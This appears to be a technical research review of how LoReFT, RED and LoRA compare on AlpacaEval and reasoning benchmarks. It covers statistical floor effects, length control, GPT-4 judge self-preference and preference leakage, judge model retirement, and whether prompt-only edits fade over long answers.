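Scores near 0% or 100% have smaller errors in percentage points, but the differences between models shrink even faster, so the models are harder to tell apart. A lead of 52 Elo points adds 7.4 percentage points to a score of 50%, 4.1 to LoRA's 2024 score of 81.5% and 3.2 to its 2026 score of 10.5%. If 10.5% is the true win rate, it is only moderately worse than 81.5% for comparing models. The floor effect becomes severe if the raw rates are really 2 or 3%, because each model's score would then depend on about 16 to 24 wins.

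Ceiling effects on version 1.0 come from the test's instructions as well as from statistics. PyPI's *alpaca eval*, the software's package page, warns that the instructions may not represent advanced use. That limitation probably makes the best closed models of the time look closer to open ones than they were. The warning applies to results like LoReFT's near-tie with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024.

Low scores on version 2.0 are common among small models tuned on modest amounts of instruction data. *TACOS* (2025), a paper on selecting training examples, reports a raw rate of 8.12% for Llama-2 7B tuned on 1,000 refined Alpaca examples, and 9.64% with noise added during training. But model size alone doesn't explain these scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* lists Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 22.9% with length control, twice the best score in the March 2026 table, although its base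 model is one version older than the one used there.

Much of that difference is probably due to the training data. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, so a model trained to imitate them perfectly would write answers of roughly that quality. Two fine-tuning methods that both achieved this would tie, even if one would outperform the other with better examples. Near-equal scores after training on Alpaca-Cleaned are therefore weaker evidence that the methods perform equally well than near-equal scores after training on the best data available.

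Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 can separate models that differ enough. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, found that it separated 83.2% of the pairs among 20 leading models at the 95% level. In the March 2026 table, only three of 21 pairs have reported 95% intervals that don't overlap. LMSYS's models came from different companies and varied far more in quality, so both the floor and the similarity of the fine-tuned models could explain why so few pairs separate in that table.

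A reference model about as strong as the tested models would fix this, because scores near 50% are the most informative. Version 1.0's reference model is too weak. The fully fine-tuned model's answers would work well as the reference, or the judge could compare ReFT's answers with LoRA's directly.

### Other length-controlled tests

A brief search found no other length-controlled comparisons of LoRA with representation editing or steering on instruction following. A further search could start with *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), which covers preference training by steering sparse features and cites the length-controlled test. For now, the direct evidence is two ReFT scores and two LoRA scores from one laboratory, on one base model and one training set.

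Related experiments either don't compare these methods or don't use a length-controlled metric. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compares trained steering vectors with LoRA and full fine-tuning, but measures accuracy on maths problems. Steering vectors came close to full fine-tuning in most cases, and where they fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap. Because the maths answers are known, scoring them involves no judge and no length bias, so these results can't replace the missing length-controlled comparison of instruction following.

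In *Activation Boundary Matching* (2025), all the low-budget methods are variants of LoRA. For Llama-2 7B trained on the WizardLM instruction data, LoRA-One has the highest raw win rate, 51.37%, but length control lowers it to 45.43%. The paper's own variant then leads by 0.10 points. Length control can therefore change the order of closely related fine-tuning methods, although this gap is far too small to establish a winner. LoRA-One's drop of nearly six points is larger than LoReFT's lead over LoRA in 2024.

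*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates against text-davinci-003, the weak reference model from version 1.0, with four training runs per method. Revisiting the 2024 scores requires length control with this reference model. However, the paper compares ways of training on preferences and uses rank-16 LoRA for all of them, so it has no LoReFT results. A LoReFT run could follow the same evaluation design.

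*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives an idea of how much length control could change the results. It compares ways of training on preferences, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and text-davinci-003 as the reference model. The same method achieved the best raw win rate, about 36%, and the best length-controlled rate, about 17%. Most methods had a higher raw rate than the baseline, but many had a lower length-controlled rate. The drop from 36% to 17% is about 175 Elo points, more than three times LoReFT's lead over LoRA in 2024. But length control could lower both LoReFT's and LoRA's scores, so the gap between them might change much less.

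## Whether the judge favours answers like its own

Length control removes only one of the judge's preferences from the score. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 judged the models' answers and had also rated the training answers that the models learned to imitate. A method could therefore gain points by teaching a model to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, whether or not people like them.

### Self-preference and related biases

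Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or answers that resemble them, beyond what their quality warrants. The condition about quality matters, because a strong model that rates its own answers above a weak model's is usually right. Three other biases can look similar in the scores:

- Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the comparison.
- Style bias means favouring lists, a confident tone or some other feature of presentation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which sentiment, as well as verbosity, swayed judges.
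- Preference leakage means favouring a model because the judge, or a relative of the judge, produced its training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) distinguishes three relations between the judge and the model that wrote the data: they can be the same model, one can be derived from the other, or they can belong to the same family.

These biases overlap in practice. A judge may favour its own answers because it likes their style, and a model trained on those answers will pick up some of that style. But they enter the two versions of AlpacaEval in different places:

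| Possible source of bias | LoReFT in 2024, version 1.0 | ReFT in March 2026, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answers | none, since GPT-4 wrote neither answer | GPT-4 Turbo wrote every reference answer |
| Answers from the judge's company | text-davinci-003 wrote every reference answer | as above |
| Training data linked to the judge | GPT-4 scored the candidate answers, and ChatGPT wrote some of them | text-davinci-003 wrote the original Alpaca answers |
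| Position | random order | random order |

A preference for answers from OpenAI's models would help the reference model in both versions, so it would lower every tested model's score. If it lowered all the log-odds equally, the ranking would stay the same, but the gaps in percentage points would change. For example, suppose GPT-4's preference for text-davinci-003 lowered each model's log-odds by 0.3 in 2024. Without it, LoRA would have scored 85.6% and LoReFT 88.9%, a gap of 3.3 points instead of 4.1.

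Position bias is the least worrying of the four here. If the judge picked whichever answer came first on 10% of prompts, regardless of content, and judged the other 90% properly, random ordering would give each method about half of that 10%. The bias would then shrink every gap by a tenth and favour neither method. How often a method's answer came first would still vary by chance, and over 805 prompts this alone would give its win rate a standard error of about 0.56 points. That is small compared with LoReFT's lead but more than twice RED's lead of 0.21.

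Style bias is harder to dismiss, because randomising the order of the answers doesn't reduce it. In extreme cases, outputs with no useful content can score highly on benchmarks that use an AI judge.

### Do judges prefer their own answers because they are better?

The simplest way to measure self-preference is to compare the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that this mixes bias with real differences in quality. It instead measures bias as the difference between the judge's scores for its own answers and "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' actual quality. In its experiments, the style of the text and the data used in the judge's later training both affected the bias.

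*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) has models answer tasks with known solutions and then judge the answers. A model's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is right and harmful if it is wrong. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer. Models showed less of this harmful preference when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

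*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses a problem that remains even when the solutions are known. A model that got a question wrong will probably also struggle to recognise the right answer. It may then choose its own wrong answer because it is uncertain, and would have chosen another model's wrong answer too. The paper tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with one from a different model. If a judge preferred its own wrong answers 40% of the time and another model's wrong answers 36% of the time (invented figures), only the 4-point difference would count as self-preference.

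This control removed most of the effect. In reproductions of four well-known papers on self-preference, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias on average. After the correction, 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers, and half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, but these results are a good reason to distrust large estimates of self-preference made without this control.

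Judges also differ greatly in how they rate their own answers. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to correct these biases without human labels, compares each judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated themselves. On the paper's own dataset, they ranged from −21% to +56%. Because the comparison is with other judges and not with the truth, a judge that was right when the others were wrong would look biased. Still, the spread is too wide to assume the size, or even the direction, of a judge's bias without measuring it.

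One proposed cause of this bias is that judges prefer familiar text. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for it, meaning that the model finds the text unsurprising. If familiarity were the only cause, a judge should treat its own answers the same as equally familiar answers from other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on outputs from twelve models, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour themselves. Among the least surprising quarter of the outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Recognition seems to matter too, since the ratio on LiveCodeBench reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own.

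For LoReFT, the HealthBench result is probably the more relevant one, because answers about health are closer to AlpacaEval's requests than programs are. It suggests that a judge has little extra preference for its own answer once both answers are equally familiar to it. But a tuned Llama-2 could still benefit from familiarity alone if its answers are more familiar to GPT-4 than another model's, and the training data gave it a chance to learn to write such answers.

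### GPT-4's part in the training data

Each UltraFeedback prompt has four answers, and Wu and colleagues trained on the one that GPT-4 had scored highest. GPT-4's ratings therefore determined all of the text that RED, LoRA and the fully fine-tuned model learned to imitate.

The Stanford group says it followed the same set-up, presumably with the same targets, but it doesn't specify them. *ReFT* describes UltraFeedback's score as a weighted combination of instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, whereas Wu and colleagues used a mean. If the Stanford group picked answers by a different score, its targets would differ from Fudan's on some prompts, which would be another, probably minor, difference between the laboratories.

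Choosing the answer that GPT-4 scores highest out of four selects for GPT-4's taste as well as for quality. Suppose each score is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, the answer's quality and its fit to GPT-4's taste. The highest of four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If taste accounts for 20% of the variance in the scores, the chosen answers are on average 1.03 × √0.8 = 0.92 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.03 × √0.2 = 0.46 standard deviations above the mean in fit to GPT-4's taste. The 20% is invented, but any share above zero has the same kind of effect. A model trained to imitate the chosen answers learns from both parts.

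This differs slightly from preference leakage as *Preference Leakage* defines it, where the judge or a related model writes the data. Here GPT-4 chose the data. Leakage in the stricter sense may also be present, because *ReFT* names ChatGPT, which is in GPT-4's family, and Google's Bard as examples of the models that wrote the candidate answers. Fudan's training set is public, so it should be possible to count how many of the chosen answers came from OpenAI's models.

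*Preference Leakage* reports that judges favoured student models related to them across several models and benchmarks, and that this bias is harder to detect than previously known biases. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found a suspiciously large gain for their imitator of GPT-4 Turbo, which fits that pattern. LoReFT is less exposed because its training answers came from a mixture of models.

### The argument that the bias cancels

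Even so, the comparison between methods would still be fair if GPT-4's preference raised every method's score equally. This is plausible because RED, LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning used the same prompts and, presumably, the same targets, and GPT-4 judged all of them.

A simple model shows when the reply works. Let the log-odds that method m beats the reference be

qₘ + λ × sₘ − c

Here qₘ is the quality of the method's answers and sₘ is how fully the method has absorbed the style that the judge favours, from 0 to 1. The weight λ is how much the judge cares about that style, and c is the strength of the reference model's answers. The gap between methods A and B is then

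(q_A − q_B) + λ × (s_A − s_B)

Using the same reference model removes c. Using the same judge gives both methods the same λ, and using the same data gives them the same style to learn. But s_A and s_B can still differ, so the bias cancels only if both methods learn the style to the same degree or if style doesn't affect the judge's verdicts.

The published scores aren't enough to tell whether the two methods absorbed the favoured style equally. Each method has one win rate, which reflects both quality and style, and different mixes of the two can produce the same rate. LoReFT's lead over LoRA is 0.30 in log-odds. With λ at 1, style would explain the whole lead if LoReFT had absorbed 90% of the favoured style and LoRA 60%. With λ at 0.3, style would explain the whole lead only if LoReFT had absorbed all of it and LoRA none, which is hard to believe of two models trained on the same answers.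 So the cancellation argument is fairly safe if GPT-4's preference for the style is weak, but not if it is strong.

It is safer among Fudan's three methods than between Fudan's LoRA and Stanford's LoReFT, because one laboratory prepared the data for all three. But even among Fudan's methods, LoRA trained for three epochs and RED for ten, and extra passes through the same answers could easily change how closely a model imitates them. RED's lead is only about 0.01 in log-odds, so with λ at 1, a difference of one percentage point in absorption would account for it.

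### Which way the bias would run

If interventions with very few parameters copy style more readily than content, the judge's stylistic preferences inflate their scores relative to LoRA's. Such interventions might learn style first because it stays much the same across thousands of training answers, while the content changes with every prompt. LoReFT's edits to the first five prompt tokens are also identical for every request, which makes them well suited to setting a general style.

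An appendix to *ReFT* describes using only five examples to adapt Meta's Llama-2 chat model to behave like GOODY-2, a parody chatbot that refuses every request. Five examples can evidently change a model's manner, though they can't teach it much content. LoReFT's score of 81.91 after 1,000 examples could also reflect a change in manner, although Llama-2 may simply have needed few examples to use what it already knew.

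RED's other results suggest the same thing. GPT-4 ranked Fudan's models with RED first, LoRA second and full fine-tuning third, but their average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which relies on answer keys, were in the opposite order. One would expect this if RED had learned more of the style and less of the substance. The evidence is weak, though, because the three win rates are too close to establish any order, and questions about school science or arithmetic measure something different from following a request. Wu and colleagues also tested the models on MT-Bench, another set of open-ended questions, and found RED on a par with the other two methods. GPT-4 was the judge there as well, so its preferences could have produced the agreement between the two tests.

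Other evidence goes against the style explanation. LoReFT beat LoRA on commonsense questions with fixed answers, where a judge's bias couldn't help it. *ReFT* also describes an experiment in which a single trained vector memorised a codebook with 256 entries, so these interventions can store specific content. LoRA has 32 times as many parameters and affects every generated token, so it might learn more of the style along with more of everything else. GPT-4's bias would then favour LoRA, and LoReFT's real lead would be larger than 4.12 points.

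A bias towards the small methods seems somewhat more likely, mainly because style is easier to learn and because LoReFT and RED trained for more epochs. But no published measurement settles the direction of the bias.

### Two judges with opposite results

The formula also shows how changing the judge can reverse a result. In an example with invented numbers, method A has a quality of 0.90 and has absorbed half of a style, while method B has a quality of 0.72 and has absorbed 90% of it. The strength of the reference, c, is zero. One judge gives the style a weight of 1.2 and the other ignores it.

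| | Method A | Method B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.90 | 0.72 | |
| Style absorbed | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Log-odds, judge who likes the style | 0.90 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.50 | 0.72 + 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.80 | +0.30 |
| Win rate, judge who likes the style | 81.8% | 85.8% | about +4 points |
| Log-odds, judge who ignores the style | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| Win rate, judge who ignores the style | 71.1% | 67.3% | about −4 points |

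With the judge that favours the style, the win rates are close to those of LoRA and LoReFT, and B leads by about 4 points. With the other judge, A leads by about the same margin. The methods tie when the style has a weight of 0.45, and B ranks first at any higher weight.

Real data would be noisier. With 805 prompts, the change in the lead between these two judges is about 2.7 standard errors if all four win rates are independent, and probably more if one pairs the verdicts by prompt. A smaller change, such as from a 4-point lead to a 2-point one, could easily be chance. Anyone who tries a second judge should therefore check the confidence interval for the change, not just which method comes first.

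A reversal would also not show which judge was right. The example assumes that the second judge ignores style, but a real judge would have its own preferences.

### Checks that separate style from quality

A good first test would be to use several judges from unrelated companies. If LoReFT led by about the same log-odds with all of them, a bias peculiar to GPT-4 couldn't explain the lead. But even unrelated judges may all favour lists or a confident tone, particularly if their developers trained them on similar data. Agreement among them would therefore be stronger evidence against favouritism towards one model family than against style bias.

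Each judge should compare every pair in both orders. This removes the effect of which answer comes first and shows which prompts have verdicts that depend on order, but it doesn't affect style bias. Two methods, three judges and two orders would take 9,660 verdicts, which isn't many for an automatic test.

A rubric, meaning a list of specific criteria, can limit the judge to correctness, which leaves it less room to reward presentation. If the request is for three ways to save water, the criteria might be that the answer gives exactly three, that each would save water and that a household could do them. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found its ratios above 1 in tests that already used rubrics, so a rubric doesn't guarantee that the judge won't favour its own answers. A rubric limited to correctness also leaves out qualities that people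 reasonably care about, such as clarity.

The most direct test of the cancellation argument is to have another model, ideally unrelated to the judge, rewrite both methods' answers in one plain style without changing their content. The judge then compares the new versions with the same reference answers. In the invented example, removing all of the favoured style would lower A's log-odds by 0.60 and B's by 1.08. Each drop estimates λ × s for that method, which can't be calculated from a single win rate. If the drops for LoRA and LoReFT were equal, the bias would have cancelled.

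The rewriting model might correct mistakes or leave things out, so people would have to check a sample of the rewrites, and using two different rewriting models would help. A cleaner but more expensive alternative is to train both methods again on answers that an unrelated family of models wrote and scored. If LoReFT still led with GPT-4 as the judge, preference leakage couldn't explain its lead.

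### Repeating the result after the judges' retirement

None of these checks is likely to be possible with the original judge any longer. The models behind AlpacaEval ran on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, gives these dates for their removal from its API, the service through which outside software uses them:

| Model | Role in AlpacaEval | Shutdown date |
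|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | reference model, version 1.0 | 4 January 2024 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | possible judge, version 1.0 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | possible judge, version 1.0 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | possible judge and reference model, version 2.0 | 26 March or 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | possible judge and reference model, version 2.0 | 23 October 2026 |

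The preview has two dates because OpenAI lists it under both. *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum, gives the October date. The October shutdowns had not yet happened when OpenAI published that list, but by November 2026 it no longer included these models among its upcoming shutdowns, so they have almost certainly gone. Microsoft also sold access to OpenAI's models, and in 2025 its *model retirements* gave 11 November of that year as the retirement date for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a well-funded team might still be able to use the models.

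OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 before either laboratory published its results, but this matters little because AlpacaEval needs only the model's saved answers to the 805 prompts. Researchers can still produce the tested models' answers from the public code and weights. Wu and colleagues had a coworker who didn't know RED install and test it, with nearly identical results, though they don't say whether the test included AlpacaEval.

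Without the judge, however, nobody can add a new score to the 2024 table. The most useful missing number is the win rate of a well-tuned LoRA trained in the Stanford set-up. A different judge could score that model today, but any difference from LoReFT's 85.60 could come from the change of judge as well as the change of method. The new judge would have to score LoRA, RED and LoReFT together, which would be a new comparison rather than a repeat of the old one. If the laboratories kept GPT-4's original verdicts, those could still give a paired interval for the old answers, but they wouldn't show how GPT-4 would have judged rewritten ones.

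Replacing GPT-4 with a later OpenAI model would only postpone the problem, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. A judge with openly available weights is better for a result that others should be able to check, because anyone can keep a copy and run it years later. Its biases still need to be measured, but they won't change.

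## What one-turn prompts leave out

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and the model answers each one in a single turn. People who use a chat model usually continue the conversation by asking for a shorter version, adding a condition or changing the subject, and the model has to keep following instructions as the conversation grows. This is a greater risk for LoReFT than for LoRA or RED, because those two act on every token the model reads or writes, while LoReFT edits only the first five and last five tokens of the prompt.

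According to *ReFT*, LoReFT's edits add the same amount of computation however long the prompt is, while RED also has to edit each generated token. But LoReFT's ten edited tokens should have the most influence when the prompt is short and only one answer follows, and AlpacaEval tests only that situation.

### Where the edits fall in a conversation

Suppose a user asks for three ways to cut a household's water use, then wants more detail on the cheapest one, and finally wants the advice as a letter to a landlord. Say the first prompt has 60 tokens, each later request adds 40, and every answer has 300. If the chat program sends the model the whole conversation afresh at each turn, the edits fall as follows:

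| Turn | Tokens in the prompt | Positions LoReFT edits | Share of the prompt | Positions LoRA and RED affect by the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1–5 and 56–60 | 16.7% | all 360 |
| 2 | 400 | 1–5 and 396–400 | 2.5% | all 700 |
| 3 | 740 | 1–5 and 736–740 | 1.4% | all 1,040 |

LoReFT makes the same edits at positions 1 to 5 in all three turns, while the other five edits move to the end of the newest request. In later turns, positions 56 to 60, which LoReFT edited in the first turn, are in the middle of the prompt and get no edit. The model therefore processes its first answer with different hidden states from the ones it had when it generated that answer.

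A chat program can also store the hidden states from earlier turns and process only the new tokens, which is faster. The old edits then stay in place, and by the third turn there are edits at positions 56–60 and 396–400 as well as at the two ends of the conversation. So two programs running the same LoReFT weights could give different replies in the third turn. With LoRA or RED, storing the states makes no difference apart from rounding, because both methods treat a token the same way whenever the model processes it.

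By default, the released ReFT code edits even fewer positions. Adila and colleagues report that it edits only the last token of each prompt, which in this conversation would be positions 60, 400 and 740.

LoReFT makes new edits in every turn, immediately before the answer starts, so there is no obvious reason for the opening of the third answer to be much worse than the opening of the first. The context changes more, because it grows long and includes earlier answers. LoRA and RED would also be used on later turns without training on them, since each UltraFeedback example pairs one prompt with one answer.

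### Why the effect might fade, and why it might not

The hypothesis is that LoReFT's effect weakens, compared with LoRA's, as an answer gets longer and a conversation goes on. Once the answer has begun, the edits can influence it only through attention, which gives each new token a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The weights add up to 1, so if the model spread them evenly, the ten edited positions would get 17% of the attention at the start of the first answer, 2.8% at its end and 1.0% at the end of the third answer.

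Attention in real models is far from even, and a model can attend strongly to a few distant tokens. Training also works against the fading of an edit's influence, because *ReFT*'s training objective covers every token of the target answer. Edits that influence the whole answer therefore score better than edits that only improve the first sentence.

The answer's own text can also sustain the effect of the edits. Once a reply opens as a helpful numbered list, even an unedited model will most likely continue the list. Earlier answers in a conversation would help later ones in the same way. This should work well for tone and format, but less well for reasoning, where each step needs a new calculation that the previous text doesn't supply.

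The Stanford group explains its weak arithmetic results by writing that "greater length necessarily reduces the effect of the intervention", but it also presents LoReFT's AlpacaEval score as proof that the method can succeed at long-form text generation. "Necessarily" seems too strong, because training and the answer's own text can sustain the effect. Both statements could still be roughly right if the weakening does little harm to ordinary replies but more to step-by-step reasoning.

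An appendix to the paper describes a memorisation experiment under the heading "A single vector is worth a thousand tokens". If one vector can control that much text, distance alone doesn't stop an edit from affecting later text. Reciting a fixed text is a favourable case, though, because each recited word helps the model predict the next.

### Arithmetic and commonsense reasoning

The arithmetic comparison in *ReFT* is the main published evidence for fading. The models had to write out their reasoning, and only the final answer counted. These are the accuracies in per cent:

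| Test | LoRA, 7B | LoReFT, 7B | LoRA, 13B | LoReFT, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 18.9 | 21.4 | 18.5 | 23.6 |
| GSM8K | 37.5 | 26.0 | 47.5 | 38.1 |
| MAWPS | 79.0 | 76.2 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| SVAMP | 52.1 | 46.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Average | 46.9 | 42.6 | 51.1 | 49.6 |

Both models are from the original LLaMA family. The GSM8K gap is far too large to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. With about 1,320 test questions, the 95% interval for LoReFT's deficit on the 7B model is roughly 8 to 15 points. LoReFT also had an advantage on this test, because the Stanford group had tuned LoReFT's settings on GSM8K training problems.

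LoReFT's lead on AQuA means very little, because each question has five options and neither method clearly beats the roughly 20% expected from guessing. Without AQuA, LoReFT trails by 6.5 points on the 7B model and 3.7 on the 13B model.

The Stanford group infers from the 13B results that its methods improve with model size. The average gap shrinks from 4.3 points to 1.5, but most of the change comes from SVAMP and AQuA. On GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, the gap shrinks only from 11.5 points to 9.4. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

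A clearer pattern appears when one sorts all six methods in the comparison by where they act:

| Where the method acts | Methods | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | LoRA and two kinds of adapter | 33.3 to 37.5 | 43.3 to 47.5 |
| Prompt only | LoReFT, DiReFT and prefix-tuning | 24.1 to 26.0 | 31.1 to 38.1 |

Prefix-tuning puts trained artificial tokens in front of the prompt. On both model sizes, the worst method that acts on every token beats the best one that acts only on the prompt. We would expect this if the influence of acting on the prompt faded over a worked solution. But the methods that act on every token also train at least 21 times as many parameters, so their greater capacity could also explain the pattern. The arithmetic comparison doesn't include RED, which would have separated the two explanations because it acts on every token with very few parameters.

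The commonsense tests are a useful contrast because the model only has to output its choice. LoReFT used the same settings as for arithmetic, except that it trained for six epochs instead of twelve. It beat LoRA by 5.5 points on LLaMA-7B, 2.8 on LLaMA-13B, 4.2 on Llama-2 7B and 5.8 on Llama-3 8B. It beat the better of two DoRA configurations by a smaller margin of 1.3 to 2.1 points.

So the same method leads when the answer is a few tokens long and trails when it is a worked solution. That fits the fading hypothesis, but the Stanford group also suggests that arithmetic may simply be harder, and these results can't rule that out. The group again copied the LoRA figures from other papers. The appendix gives a limit of 32 new tokens for both kinds of test, which would cut off most worked GSM8K solutions. Since LoReFT still solved a quarter of the GSM8K problems, the limit probably applied only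 to the multiple-choice tests.

### The reasoning results from March 2026

Adila and colleagues also compared LoRA and ReFT on six reasoning tasks. They applied ReFT at every layer but only to prompt tokens, choosing between the last token and the first seven plus the last seven. They searched over five learning rates for each method. In one of the tasks, ListOps, the model is given a long nested expression of list operations and has to produce only the final number.

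| Model | GSM8K, LoRA | GSM8K, ReFT | ListOps, LoRA | ListOps, ReFT | Average against full fine-tuning, LoRA | Average against full fine-tuning, ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.8 | 31.6 | 60.0 | 49.3 | −2.2 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.6 | 11.6 | 53.6 | 50.3 | −1.7 | −10.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 37.6 | 37.7 | 78.0 | 68.7 | +0.8 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8 | 40.1 | 67.6 | 64.4 | +0.1 | −2.8 |

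ReFT has a lower average than LoRA on all four models, with about a tenth of the parameters. Averaged over the models, it trails LoRA by 3.7 points on GSM8K, where the two roughly tie on two models, and by 6.7 points on the four tasks with short answers (ListOps, BoolQ, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge). If fading over long answers were the main problem, the gap should be largest on GSM8K, which needs longer answers.

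These results also conflict with the commonsense results from Stanford. LoReFT beat LoRA on WinoGrande with every model the Stanford group tried, but here ReFT lost to LoRA with every model. With Llama 3.2 1B, ReFT scored 49.3% on this two-option test, so it had apparently learned nothing useful. Short training is a likely reason. Adila and colleagues trained for one pass through some 9,000 WinoGrande examples, or about 1,200 steps. The Stanford group made six passes through a combined set of 170,000 examples, or about 32,000 steps if the batch size was 32. Adila and colleagues made three passes through GSM8K, which may be why ReFT did relatively well on it.

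ReFT trails LoRA on ListOps with all four models, though the Gemma gap is uncertain because LoRA's five runs there had a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Short training can't explain ReFT's lower scores here as easily, since ListOps has 96,000 training examples. The answers are too short to test whether ReFT's effect fades within an answer. But the long inputs resemble the later turns of a conversation in one way, since the model needs information from the middle of a long text and ReFT edits only the beginning and end.

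Comparing ReFT with post-block steering, the team's own method, comes closest to isolating the effect of where the edits fall. The two methods had the same number of parameters and the same learning rates to choose from, but post-block steering's formula doesn't restrict it to particular positions. On the three smaller models, it beat ReFT on ListOps by between 5 and 16 points. If it does act on every token, this is decent evidence that editing only the beginning and end of a long prompt hurts performance. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ReFT's formula also has constraints that post-block steering drops.

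### What the model loses on other tasks

One-turn instruction tests also miss damage to abilities that their prompts don't use. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) measured such damage for both ReFT and LoRA in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. The paper proposes CLAS, a steering method that adds a fixed direction to the hidden states with a strength that depends on the context. For comparison, they trained ReFT and LoRA on ten examples of a target task, then tested the tuned models on eleven tasks with 50 prompts each.

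Unlike the published LoReFT set-up, this one uses the DiReFT variant at every layer and every token, on models that can already follow instructions, so it provides no evidence about editing representations only at prompt tokens. But it compares the two methods at similarly small parameter counts, which the 2024 experiments on Llama-2 did not. On Llama 3.1 8B, rank-1 ReFT has 262,176 parameters, and rank-1 LoRA on one feed-forward matrix per layer has about 590,000.

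LoRA and ReFT scored nearly the same on the target tasks. Averaged over four models and eleven tasks, LoRA scored 68.8% and ReFT 68.3% with ten training examples. With 100 examples, LoRA led by 85.0% to 82.3%, and with 450, ReFT led by 82.4% to 81.2%. These results weaken the idea that editing hidden states uses a few hundred thousand parameters much better than LoRA does, at least for teaching an instruction-tuned model a narrow behaviour.

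The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, over all eleven tasks and four models:

| Target task | LoRA, rank 1 | ReFT, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 8 | ReFT, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (step-by-step reasoning) | −3.0 | −6.9 | −3.3 | −6.5 |
| ToxicChat (refusing harmful requests) | −19.6 | −27.3 | −15.0 | −12.9 |
| JailbreakBench (not refusing) | −58.9 | −53.0 | −58.2 | −55.2 |

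The GSM8K row is the most informative. ReFT lost about twice as much as LoRA, and it lost more in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models and three ranks. Most of the individual comparisons are noisy because each uses 550 answers, but their agreement is hard to attribute to chance.

The other two rows are harder to interpret. A model trained on ten refusals can easily start refusing everything. Rank-1 ReFT lost 92 points on GSM8K this way with Llama 3.1 70B, while LoRA lost 26. Hsu and colleagues point out that some lost accuracy is desirable, such as when a safety-trained model declines to summarise adult content. Rank 8 more than halved ReFT's losses on this target, but the team also used a lower learning rate at rank 8, so either change could be responsible. With JailbreakBench as the target, neither method learned the intended behaviour and both ruined the model, so those results mainly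 show the effects of training on ten examples rather than how much accuracy a successful adaptation loses.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that narrow benchmarks are crucial for finding this damage, because broad tasks such as their Alpaca prompts degrade only minimally. That is true of some of their steered models but not of all the fine-tuned ones, since rank-1 LoRA lost between 75 and 97 points on the Alpaca prompts after training on JailbreakBench. Narrow benchmarks still make sense for milder losses, which a test of ordinary requests could miss. For example, after training on GSM8K, rank-1 ReFT lost between 29 and 42 points on writing in an overly complex style, and LoRA lost between 19 and 28.

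For the published methods, the closest evidence on retention is RED's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which was about one point below LoRA's. The difference is in the same direction as in the GSM8K row, but the two experiments have little else in common.

### Instructions that a program can check

Benchmarks in the style of IFEval give a model instructions that a program can check, such as to answer in under 100 words, use no commas or end with a given sentence. Because a program, not a judge, scores the answers, a preference for long answers or for GPT-4's style can't affect the score.

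Instructions that apply to a whole answer, such as "use no commas", can also reveal whether a method's effect fades as the answer gets longer. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of breaking the rule. An answer of 10 sentences then complies 82% of the time, and one of 50 sentences complies 36% of the time. If the chance rises to 4% after the 25th sentence, the 50-sentence answers comply only 22% of the time, while the rate for 10-sentence answers stays the same. Recording where the first violation occurs would distinguish a method whose effect fades from one with a small, constant error rate.

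Hsu and colleagues ran a demanding test of this kind on their own method, CLAS. The model had to return a structured record with three fields, two containing opposite rewrites of a document (for example, one more negative and one more positive) and the third containing an exact copy. A program checked the format and measured how closely the copy matched the original. Steering with a fixed strength never did well on both rewrites at once, and strong settings broke the format. CLAS managed both rewrites, and its copies typically had a similarity above 0.98.

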